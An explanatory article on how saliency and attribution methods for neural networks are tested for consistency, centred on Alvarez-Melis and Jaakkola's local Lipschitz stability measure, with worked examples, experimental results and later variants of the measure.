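# Consistency of explanations with what a model has learned: the Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test and its use on saliency methods

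## Saliency methods and three meanings of a consistent explanation

A saliency method, also called an attribution method, scores how much each feature of an input influenced one prediction of a machine-learning model. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and the scores can be drawn as a saliency map, which is bright where a pixel mattered to the prediction and dark where it did not. People use these methods mostly to check what a model relies on. For example, *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) cites a pneumonia detector that had learned to pick up image regions such as a metal token that radiologists place in chest X-rays. The token indicated the hospital, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, so the detector performed reasonably well for a bad reason, which a saliency map highlighting the token would have exposed.

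Knowing when to trust a saliency map is much harder, because nobody has a list of the pixels that the network used. If a map highlights a patch of empty background, the network may have relied on that patch, or the method may have produced an artefact. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished these two cases.

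Consistency tests let researchers evaluate a saliency map without knowing the correct explanation. The experimenter either changes something that should not affect the map and checks that it stays the same, or changes something that should affect the map and checks that it changes. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) at MIT changed the input very slightly. Other researchers changed the network's weights, the training labels or the training run. Researchers have used the word "consistency" for all of these tests, although they test different things.

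### A digit classifier, and where chance enters

Many of the experiments use MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier receives 784 numbers, from 0 for the black background to 1 for white ink. It computes ten scores from them, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest score.

In a plain network, the first layer computes a few hundred weighted sums of the pixels, adds a constant (a bias) to each, and replaces every negative result with zero, a step called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The next layer does the same to the results of the first, and the final layer produces the ten scores. The plain network that Watson and colleagues trained has two middle layers of 412 and 512 units, and about 540,000 weights and biases in total. A convolutional network, the usual choice for images, instead slides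 small grids of weights across the picture. Each grid produces a feature map, which records where in the image the grid's pattern occurs.

During training, the program takes a small batch of labelled images, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next batch. The weights start at random values, and the images arrive in a random order. Many networks also train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. A single number, the random seed, usually fixes all of these random choices.

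What the seed controls depends on the experiment. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), a study of 200 language models fine-tuned on a classification task, the seed set the data order, the dropout and the starting weights of only the final classification layers, because the rest of each model was already trained. Watson and colleagues varied the seed and the data order, but also the dropout rate, which is a design setting rather than a random factor.

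Accuracy barely varied across seeds. Their convolutional networks averaged 99.22 percent on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The weights differed each time, and it is an open question whether the explanations did too.

### How the methods compute their scores

Write S(x) for the score of the class in question and xᵢ for the value of pixel i.

The oldest method here is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it well, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives:

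$$\text{gradient}_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

They drew the absolute value of the gradient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list this method as "Saliency", but that name is easily confused with the whole family of saliency methods, so "the gradient" is a better name.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as an estimate of how the score would change if the pixel went to zero.

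A three-pixel example is enough to tell these two methods apart. The model S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ gives the input (0.1, 0, 1) a score of 0.3 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.8.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

The gradient ranks pixel 1 highest and pixel 3 lowest, while gradient times input ranks pixel 3 highest. Both rows are correct. The gradient measures how much the score responds to a small change in each pixel, while the products are the contributions that add up to 0.8. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call these local and global attributions in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Their example compares an investment of 100,000 that grows by 5 percent with one of 1,000 that grows tenfold. The next dollar would earn more in the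 small investment, but the large one accounts for most of the final capital.

Pixel 2 shows a side effect of multiplying by the input, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*. A pixel with value zero can never appear in the resulting map. The background of an MNIST digit is all zeros, so gradient times input leaves it blank whatever the network has learned about it.

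Both methods fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is plainly the reason the output is 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, normally a black image, to the actual input:

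$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores of all pixels always sum to S(x) − S(x′).

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the score itself and hands it backwards through the network. Each unit j divides its share Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each put into its weighted sum:

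$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here zⱼ is that weighted sum, including the bias. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the procedure reduces to gradient times input when the units are piecewise linear, and Ancona and colleagues proved the equivalence for the common variant of the rule in networks that use only ReLUs. Agreement between the two methods on such networks is therefore no evidence for either. On a linear model with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and occlusion also give the same numbers as gradient times input.

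*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced occlusion, which covers part of an image and observes the classifier's output. The score of a patch is S(x) minus S with the patch covered, so the method needs no derivatives. The resulting map depends a good deal on the size of the patch. In a demonstration by Ancona and colleagues, only the larger patches produced maps that focused on the main subject of the photograph.

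Grad-CAM works on the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. It averages the gradient over each feature map to get a weight αₖ, then takes the weighted sum of the maps and sets negative values to zero: $\text{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks used in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), and is then stretched to the size of the image. Two such maps have less room to differ in fine detail than two pixel-level maps, which may partly explain a good result for Grad-CAM in a comparison.

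SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x + \text{noise}_k)$$

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad because the derivative for a single pixel can change sharply between images that look the same to a person. They saw little change in the saliency maps when averaging over more than 50 samples.

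LIME and SHAP use only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME generates many variations of an input, records the network's score for each, and fits a simple model to the results, typically a linear one with few terms. The coefficients are the explanation. On images, LIME usually switches whole patches on and off. SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Calculating it exactly means starting from a baseline, revealing the features one at a time, crediting each with the change in score when it appears, and averaging over every possible order. With 784 pixels there are far too many orders to try, so practical versions approximate the average.

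Even when credit is calculated exactly, the result depends on the choice of method. For example, if the score is the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley rule gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

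### Comparing two maps

Every consistency test ends with two maps and a number for how alike they are. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, pixel by pixel. Rank correlation (Spearman's, usually) ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only their order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes from work on image quality and compares average brightness, contrast and pattern. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

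$$\frac{2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

with μ for the mean of a map, σ² for its variance and σ_AB for the covariance of the two. Software normally computes it in small windows and averages. A fourth measure takes the highest-scoring pixels of each map and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies it to the top 5, 15 and 25 percent of pixels.

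Consider maps of four pixels: A = (1, 2, 3, 4), B = (10, 20, 30, 40) and C = (2, 1, 4, 3).

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Rank correlation | SSIM | Overlap of top two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 49.3 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| A and C | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

By distance and SSIM, C is far closer to A than B is. By rank correlation, B matches A perfectly and C does not. By overlap, B and C match A equally well. Dividing each map by its largest value would make A and B identical, so B would then be the closer match by distance and SSIM too. A result can therefore depend on whether the experimenter rescaled the maps first.

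Ignoring signs causes a worse problem. The maps (4, −3, 2, −1) and (−4, 3, −2, 1) give opposite directions for every pixel's effect on the score, yet their absolute values are the same. This also happens with real maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of absolute values and the SSIM stayed high, while the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero.

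Watson and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to predict which of two networks a map came from. Consistency is 1 if the classifier is right half the time, no better than chance, and 0 if it is always right. The measure is very sensitive, perhaps too sensitive. Two networks could score 0 even if their maps differed only in that one network's were always slightly brighter.

### Three questions and a fourth

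Input stability means that a method gives nearly identical explanations for nearly identical inputs to one fixed network. Dependence on learning means that the method's map changes when the experimenter replaces the trained weights, or the true labels, with random ones. Retraining consistency means that the method gives similar explanations for the same input across networks retrained on the same task to similar accuracy. Training noise is the differences between these networks that come from the seed rather than the task.

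A faithful explanation, by contrast, correctly reports what the given network used, whether or not using it was sensible. A faithful map of the pneumonia detector shows the metal token. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) measure faithfulness by resetting random groups of features to a baseline value and correlating the change in the network's score with the sum of the map's values for those features. No map can do perfectly on this measure in general, because one number per pixel cannot represent interactions between pixels. Ancona and colleagues proved that the gradient-based methods they compared, and single-pixel occlusion, match the change in score for groups of every size only when the network behaves like a linear model.

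An invented classifier shows how these properties come apart. Suppose its score for the digit 7 is

$$S = 2s + w\cdot\text{ReLU}(b - 0.1)$$

where s is the brightness along the stroke of the 7 and b is the brightness of one stray pixel in the corner, which counts only when it exceeds 0.1. In every training image that corner is black. No training image therefore produces an error signal for w, and w stays at whatever random value it started with, say 0.8 under one seed and −0.6 under another. On clean images the two networks give identical scores. On an image with a speck of dust in the corner, with s = 0.9 and b = 0.5, they give 2.12 and 1.56.

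The gradient map has two entries here, stroke and corner. For the dusty image, it is (2, 0.8) under the first seed and (2, −0.6) under the second. Each map is exactly accurate for its own network, and neither changes when the image changes slightly, but retraining flips the sign of the corner entry.

When the speck is fainter, at b = 0.09, the map is (2, 0) under both seeds. If b rises to 0.11, the first network's map jumps to (2, 0.8). The map changes by 0.8 when the input changes by 0.02, a ratio of 40. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure is the largest such ratio near an input. The map is still faithful, because the jump reflects a sharp corner in the network at b = 0.1.

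Finally, take a fake method that ignores the network and returns the image itself.

| Map | Input stability | Dependence on learning | Retraining consistency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, clear speck (b = 0.5) | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Gradient, faint speck (b = 0.09) | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Copy of the image | pass | fail | pass | fail |

The copy passes two of the three consistency tests but is worthless as an explanation. It is less far-fetched than it looks, because Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which does not depend on any network, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. The gradient fails a test on each of the two images, even though it is correct on both.

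Some evidence suggests that the properties are also distinct in real networks. Watson and colleagues compared the retraining consistency of SHAP maps with two standard quality scores. The correlation was 0.4 with infidelity, an error measure for faithfulness, and −0.3 with sensitivity to small input changes. They tested only ten kinds of model, so neither figure is precise, but they would probably have detected a strong correlation.

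Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's two 2018 papers, the workshop paper and a longer one on self-explaining neural networks, test input stability but not the effect of retraining. Adebayo and colleagues developed the randomisation tests for dependence on learning, and Watson's group and others made the retraining comparisons.

In the closing discussion of the workshop paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that has learned to give importance to both the object and background noise, though the noise matters only for some inputs. They ask whether an explanation should include the noisy pixels. For debugging, they think it probably should. For understanding the phenomenon behind the data, they want the explanation to include only what the model uses consistently in the neighbourhood of an input, which may require the explanation to be more stable than the model itself. They did not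 test this experimentally. There is a separate dispute about whether two accurate networks should agree in the first place.

### The same words for different things

The literature defines "consistency" in several incompatible ways. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, complain that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, and later work has not resolved this. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* reserves "consistency" for comparisons between models trained on the same task and "stability" for comparisons between similar inputs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses "stability" for agreement across training seeds, which *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* calls "consistency".

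*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 sources, gives "consistency" another meaning, that a method produces the same explanation when it is run again on the same input and model. It classifies both of the 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola papers under "continuity" and the randomisation tests under "fidelity". *ConceptSMILE* (2026) also uses "consistency" to mean agreement between repeated runs. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses it partly in this sense, but also requires that two models with the same output for an input get the same explanation, whatever their architecture.

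Repeatability of this kind isolates noise in the method itself. The gradient is repeatable because it is deterministic. LIME draws random samples, so two runs on the same image can differ. An experiment that compares LIME maps across training seeds therefore mixes the method's noise with training noise unless it measures the two separately. The study of 200 language models avoided this by using LRP, which is deterministic.

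## The Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test: similar inputs, similar explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola presented their test at a 2018 workshop on human interpretability in machine learning. They wanted an explanation to stay nearly the same when a small change to the input barely changes the prediction, for two reasons. First, people assume an explanation for one input also holds for nearby inputs, which is possible only if it stays roughly constant. Second, people may want to predict outputs for nearby inputs by using the explanation as a simple substitute for the model, and a stable explanation remains approximately right in a small neighbourhood.

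For example, suppose the gradient for some image is 3 at one pixel. A user would predict that brightening the pixel by 0.05 raises the score by 0.15. If the gradient drops to −1 after the first 0.01, the score ends up 0.01 lower than it started. The gradient was correct at the original image, but it predicts the effect of brightening the pixel only up to 0.01.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalised this worry in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions that the model might be, keep those that give the observed prediction at x, and then keep only those that also have the observed explanation at x. They call the explanation informative if this last step reduces the set's complexity, meaning its ability to fit random labels. For gradients of arbitrary differentiable functions, the complexity does not drop at all. The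 proof takes whichever function fits the labels best and changes it in a tiny neighbourhood of x so that its gradient at x matches the observed one. This leaves its values at the labelled points unchanged, so the remaining set can fit random labels as well as before.

Günther and colleagues' remedy is to supply the gradient together with a radius and a guarantee that, within that radius, the gradient changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved. With this guarantee, the gradient is informative about any differentiable function whose slope has a known bound. This supports both of the 2018 reasons well, but the guarantee must cover the whole neighbourhood, and testing a few hundred nearby points does not establish that.

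### The ratio and its maximum

A function is Lipschitz continuous if some constant L exists such that its outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between its inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not want a single L for all inputs, because nobody expects the map for a handwritten 3 to resemble the map for an 8. They used a local version. Writing E(x) for the explanation of input x, E is locally Lipschitz if every point x₀ has some δ > 0 and some L such that

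$$\|x - x_0\| < \delta \;\text{ implies }\; \|E(x) - E(x_0)\| \le L\,\|x - x_0\|$$

A smaller L means a more stable explanation. Since nobody knows L in advance, they estimate it by searching for the worst case within a fixed radius ε:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\|E(x) - E(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

Here $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the ball of radius ε around x. This formula has "max" where the paper prints "argmax", because the paper's experiments report the largest ratio, not the input x′ that produces it. Later papers that use the measure also write "max", including *There is More to Attention* (2025), which applies it to vision transformers.

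Some inputs, such as a yes-or-no answer on a form, cannot change by a small amount. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restrict x′ to the real examples in the test set that lie within ε of x. This version is trivial to compute and never involves an unnatural input, but it is weaker because a test point may have few or no close neighbours.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no passing threshold for either version. A reasonable value depends on the application, so they only compare methods with each other.

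A model with two features is enough to work the ratio by hand. Let the score be S = 4x₁² + x₂. The gradient is then (8x₁, 1), and gradient times input is (8x₁², x₂). At the input (0.50, 0.20) these give (4, 1) and (2, 0.20). Three neighbours within a radius of 0.1 give:

| Neighbour x′ | Distance | Gradient at x′ | Ratio | Gradient times input at x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.30) | 0.10 | (4, 1) | 0 | (2, 0.30) | 1.0 |
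| (0.53, 0.24) | 0.05 | (4.24, 1) | 4.8 | (2.25, 0.24) | 5.0 |
| (0.60, 0.20) | 0.10 | (4.80, 1) | 8.0 | (2.88, 0.20) | 8.8 |

No other point in the ball gives a larger value than the last row, so the estimates are 8.0 for the gradient and 8.8 for gradient times input. The argmax for gradient times input is (0.60, 0.20). Searching only the first two neighbours would have given estimates of 4.8 and 5.0.

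### Linear models and ReLU networks

For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the gradient is the list of weights. It is the same everywhere, so the ratio is zero. Gradient times input gives feature i the score wᵢxᵢ. If the input changes by hᵢ in each feature, the scores change by wᵢhᵢ, and the ratio is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}} \;\le\; \max_i |w_i|$$

The ratio reaches this limit when only the feature with the largest weight changes. For the model S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃, the estimate is 0 for the gradient and 3 for gradient times input.

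A map of contributions should change when a contribution does, so the value of 3 is not a defect. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends comparing explanations of sensitivity and explanations of contribution separately. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare the two kinds together.

ReLU networks behave much worse. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network is linear as long as no unit switches. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) explains that the gradient is therefore constant within each region of inputs and can jump where a unit switches. For the classifier with a stray corner pixel, S = 2s + 0.8·ReLU(b − 0.1), the gradient map changes by 0.8 at b = 0.1. A step from b = 0.09 to just past this boundary is slightly longer than 0.01, so the ratio is nearly 80. Starting from b = 0.099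 the ratio is nearly 800, and from b = 0.0999 it is nearly 8,000. In general, an input at distance t from a jump of size J has a ratio of about J/t, which grows without bound as t shrinks.

The definition and the estimate give different results here. At b = 0.09, the definition allows δ = 0.005, and the gradient is constant within that distance, so L = 0 satisfies the definition. A small enough δ gives the same result at almost every input of every ReLU network. The estimate is large only because ε is fixed and the boundary is closer than ε.

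In real networks the boundaries can be very close to the inputs. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) reports the distance from each of the 10,000 MNIST test images to the nearest point where a unit switches, for a network with four fully connected layers and 98 percent accuracy. The median distance was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091, and no two test images shared a region. The 2018 experiments used a radius of 0.1, eleven times the largest distance, so on a network like this one every search would cross a boundary. Each crossing may change the gradient only slightly, though, because it switches one unit out of many.

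Methods that remove features and measure the change in score avoid these jumps. Occlusion gives the corner pixel the drop in S(x) when b is set to zero, which is 0.8·ReLU(b − 0.1). This rises gradually from zero as b passes 0.1. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*. If the model's score changes by at most L times the distance moved, exact SHAP values for d features change by at most 2√d·L times that distance. For MNIST, this gives a loose limit of 56L. The gradient has no such limit. In the corner-pixel example, the score changes by at most about 2.2 times the distance moved, but the gradient ratio is still unbounded.

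Integrated Gradients can do well or badly on this test. On the corner pixel it agrees with occlusion. But when the score is the smaller of two numbers, moving from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1) shifts a full unit of credit from one feature to the other, so the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input is 100. The Shapley rule splits the credit equally at both points, so its ratio is zero.

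In theory, then, exact SHAP values should be steadier than gradients in a ReLU network. The experiments pointed the other way.

### What the experiments found

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven methods: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. They searched for the worst neighbour with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next input to try. They could not follow derivatives because most of the explanation methods are not differentiable from end to end. They allowed each search 200 evaluations, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow.

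Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set ε to 0.1 but searched a box instead of a ball, because that is easier. In the box, each pixel can change by up to 0.1 independently. For a 28 by 28 image, a corner of this box is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 away from the original, 28 times the radius in the formula. The neighbours were still similar images, but not quite as similar as the formula requires.

The tests on tabular data covered only LIME and SHAP, because the other methods need access to a network's gradients or activations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained random forests (collections of decision trees) on several datasets from the public UCI repository and ran the search for a random sample of test points. The sample had 200 points according to the text, but 100 according to a figure caption. In an example from the Boston housing data, two extremely close inputs received considerably different explanations.

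COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, consists of categorical variables, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the version of their test restricted to real examples. The model was a logistic regression, and the test set had about 600 people. They show the worst pair of neighbours for each of the two methods, but these pairs were chosen because they are extreme, so they don't show how common such disagreements are.

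Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared all seven methods on MNIST, using a convolutional network. They first added random noise to a single digit. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the maps changed considerably, and the LIME and occlusion maps changed dramatically. They then ran the worst-case search on 100 test images. Small changes to the images affected the maps from every method, and LIME's were affected most.

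For photographs, the search was too slow to run on a whole dataset, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried it on a few images with a ResNet, a deep convolutional network. In their published example, the network gave the class "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for the original photograph and 0.7307 for the altered one. People can hardly tell the two images apart, but their gradient maps are very different.

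The paper concludes that most of the methods are not robust, and that those which only query the model, such as LIME, are more prone to instability than those which use gradients. LIME did worst even with only a fifth of the search budget, which is more striking because a shorter search should find smaller ratios.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's sensitivity to small input changes to its use of whole image patches. Only a few patches appear in an explanation, so a slight change in the input can add or remove one. LIME's random sampling is another possible cause. When x′ is close to x, the random difference between two runs stays about the same size while the distance in the denominator shrinks, so the ratio becomes very large even if the model is perfectly smooth. The paper does not mention fixing LIME's random numbers, so some of LIME's apparent sensitivity to the input may be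 noise in the method itself.

The ranking has not held up in every test either. Yeh and colleagues measured the largest change in the explanation without dividing by the distance. On MNIST, this was 0.35 for SHAP, 0.47 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for gradient times input. SHAP was also the steadiest of the three on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These results fit the theory better. It is probably safer to conclude that LIME with default settings was unstable than that all methods of its type are.

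The ResNet example is different because the gradient has no sampling noise. Each map is the exact derivative of the score at its own image. The instability comes from the network, whose gradient changed sharply between the two images while its output barely changed.

### What a high or low ratio can mean

The ratio never compares an explanation with the model. A method that returns the same map for every input has a ratio of zero, the best possible, and a method that returns the image itself has a ratio of exactly 1. In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) tested a fixed map, dark in the top left corner and bright everywhere else, and it beat all seven genuine methods in their comparison. In Günther and colleagues' framework, such a map is uninformative however stable it is, because an explanation that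 ignores the model rules out no functions.

The ratio also depends on units. Multiplying every score in a map by ten multiplies the ratio by ten without changing what the map shows. Changing the units of the input also changes the ratio, by different amounts for different methods. If pixels are stored on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, distances between images grow by a factor of 255 and every derivative shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio for the gradient falls by a factor of 255², or 65,025. Gradient times input gives the same scores as before, so its ratio falls by a factor of only 255. In the two-feature example, the ratios were close, at 8.0 for the gradient and 8.8 for gradient times input. On the new scale, gradient times input looks 280 times less stable than the gradient, although the model and the explanations have the same content. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe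 the ratio as unitless, but it is unitless only for methods whose scores are in the same units as the input.

The search budget also limits the test, because a search can only find a lower bound on the true maximum, and two hundred tries cover little of a 784-dimensional space. For a method without random sampling, a high result proves that the explanation changes, but a low result may only mean that the search missed the neighbours that would have given a high one. Xu-Darme and colleagues measured how much this matters on 50 photographs, with 50 neighbours each, chosen either at random or by stepping in the direction that lowered the class score fastest.

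| Method | Ratio, random neighbours | Ratio, chosen neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 1.79 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 10.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 8.99 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.99 | 38.77 |

The gradient was steadier than Integrated Gradients on random neighbours and less steady on chosen ones, but the values varied so much between photographs that neither difference means much. SmoothGrad's poor result is surprising for a method designed to reduce fluctuation. Each map was an average over only ten noisy copies of the photograph, so leftover sampling noise is a likely reason, as with LIME.

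The most serious objection is that the model may be unstable. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits at the root on whether a feature exceeds 3. Inputs at 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, and the tree may use entirely different features for each, in which case a correct explanation has to change between them. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) likewise argues that a high ratio may simply reflect the local shape of the classifier's decision boundary, and *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out that the usual stability measures assume a smooth model.

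This objection applies fully to the UCI experiments, because a random forest is a collection of such trees. Its output is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the splits. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that they want small changes that leave the prediction nearly the same, but their formula doesn't require this, so the search can pick a neighbour on the far side of a split. The high values for LIME and SHAP on the forests could come from the explanation methods, the forests or both. The MNIST noise example and the ResNet example are more convincing on this point, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that the prediction hardly changed in those cases.

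Subhash and colleagues note that requiring a low ratio everywhere would also prevent an explanation from responding strongly to any small change in the input, even one that flips the model's prediction. They would prefer to make explanations as stable as possible while holding them to a given standard of faithfulness.

### Later versions of the measure

Several groups have tried to separate the explanation's instability from the model's. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, considered only neighbours with the same predicted class and replaced the denominator. One of their three measures divides by the change in the model's output h, meaning its raw scores before conversion to probabilities:

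$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{E(x)-E(x')}{E(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\|h(x)-h(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A second version divides by the relative change in the activations of a hidden layer, and the third by the relative change in the input. The numerator is a percentage change, so multiplying all scores by ten no longer changes the result. However, the percentage change is undefined where an original score is zero, as is usual for gradient times input on the black background of a digit.

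The instability score depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Dividing by the change in output keeps the score low for a large change in the explanation only if the prediction also changed substantially. In the ResNet example, the probability changed by 0.0001. If the raw scores changed as little, this measure would rate the gradient as extremely unstable. Dividing by the change in hidden-layer activations could give a lower score for the same pair of images, because a network can reach the same answer through different activations. Agarwal and colleagues proposed the hidden-layer version for that situation.

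They then tested six explanation methods, and a control that assigned random scores, on three tabular datasets about credit, bail and income. For each dataset, they used 100 test points with 50 perturbed copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the hidden-layer and output versions, by an average of 12.7 percent.

Xu-Darme and colleagues use a different measure, which they call Local Surrogate Stability. They treat each map as a list of slopes and use it to predict the model's score in a straight line from the map's own image. For two neighbouring images, they compare the two predictions at the midpoint and divide the gap by the distance between the images. In the corner-pixel example, the maps at b = 0.09 and b = 0.11 differ by 0.8, but both predict the same score at b = 0.10, so the gap for this pair is zero. The fixed map, which had a perfect score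 of zero on the original ratio, scored worst on this measure, at 3.70, and the gradient scored 0.00 on random neighbours.

This fixes the constant-map problem but changes what is being tested. Local Surrogate Stability ranked the seven genuine methods exactly as an existing measure of local faithfulness did, which tests how well a map predicts the model's score at nearby images. It also suits the gradient, whose scores are slopes, better than methods whose scores are contributions.

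Other versions keep the comparison with the input but don't measure the worst case. Subhash and colleagues explain that a few isolated points can determine a maximum even if the explanation is smooth everywhere else, and that an average is much easier to estimate from random samples. Bhatt, Weller and Moura average the change in the explanation over nearby inputs. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn an average change Δ into an index, 1/(1 + Δ), which is 1 for a perfectly stable explanation and approaches 0 for a very unstable one. Khan and colleagues use the probability that the ratio for a pair of nearby inputs stays below a chosen limit.

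These choices give very different impressions of the same explanation. One example is the gradient map of the corner-pixel classifier at b = 0.09. If b varies evenly between 0.07 and 0.11 and the stroke stays fixed, one neighbour in four lies beyond the boundary.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest ratio | nearly 80 |
| Largest change in the map | 0.8 |
| Average change in the map | 0.2 |
| Index 1/(1 + Δ) | 0.83 |
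| Share of neighbours with a ratio of 10 or less | 0.75 |
| Local Surrogate Stability | nearly 0.4 |

An index of 0.83 sounds rather good, but a ratio of 80 sounds terrible. The index also depends on the map's scale, so multiplying the map by ten lowers the index to 0.33. The worst case is the relevant figure for a user worried about deliberate manipulation, but the average is more realistic for ordinary camera or sensor noise.

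The original criterion is still used alongside these alternatives, sometimes in a stronger form. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists Lipschitz stability as an axiom for explanation methods and requires one constant for all pairs of inputs, however distant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had rejected this global version.

### Should an explanation include noisy pixels?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were aware of the problem of unstable models, and their classifier that relies partly on background noise was an example. They doubt that there is one right answer about whether an explanation should include the noisy pixels. In their view, an explanation for debugging probably should, but one for understanding should include only what the classifier uses consistently around the input. In a companion paper, they trained networks with stable explanations built in.

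How to read Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's results depends on what the explanation is for. For someone debugging the ResNet, the two different maps are both correct, and the high ratio is a useful discovery about the network. But the same maps show that the gradient fails as an explanation for someone who wants to understand what the network has learned about bull mastiffs. The experiments measured how much the explanations changed, and the ratio can't determine which reading is right.

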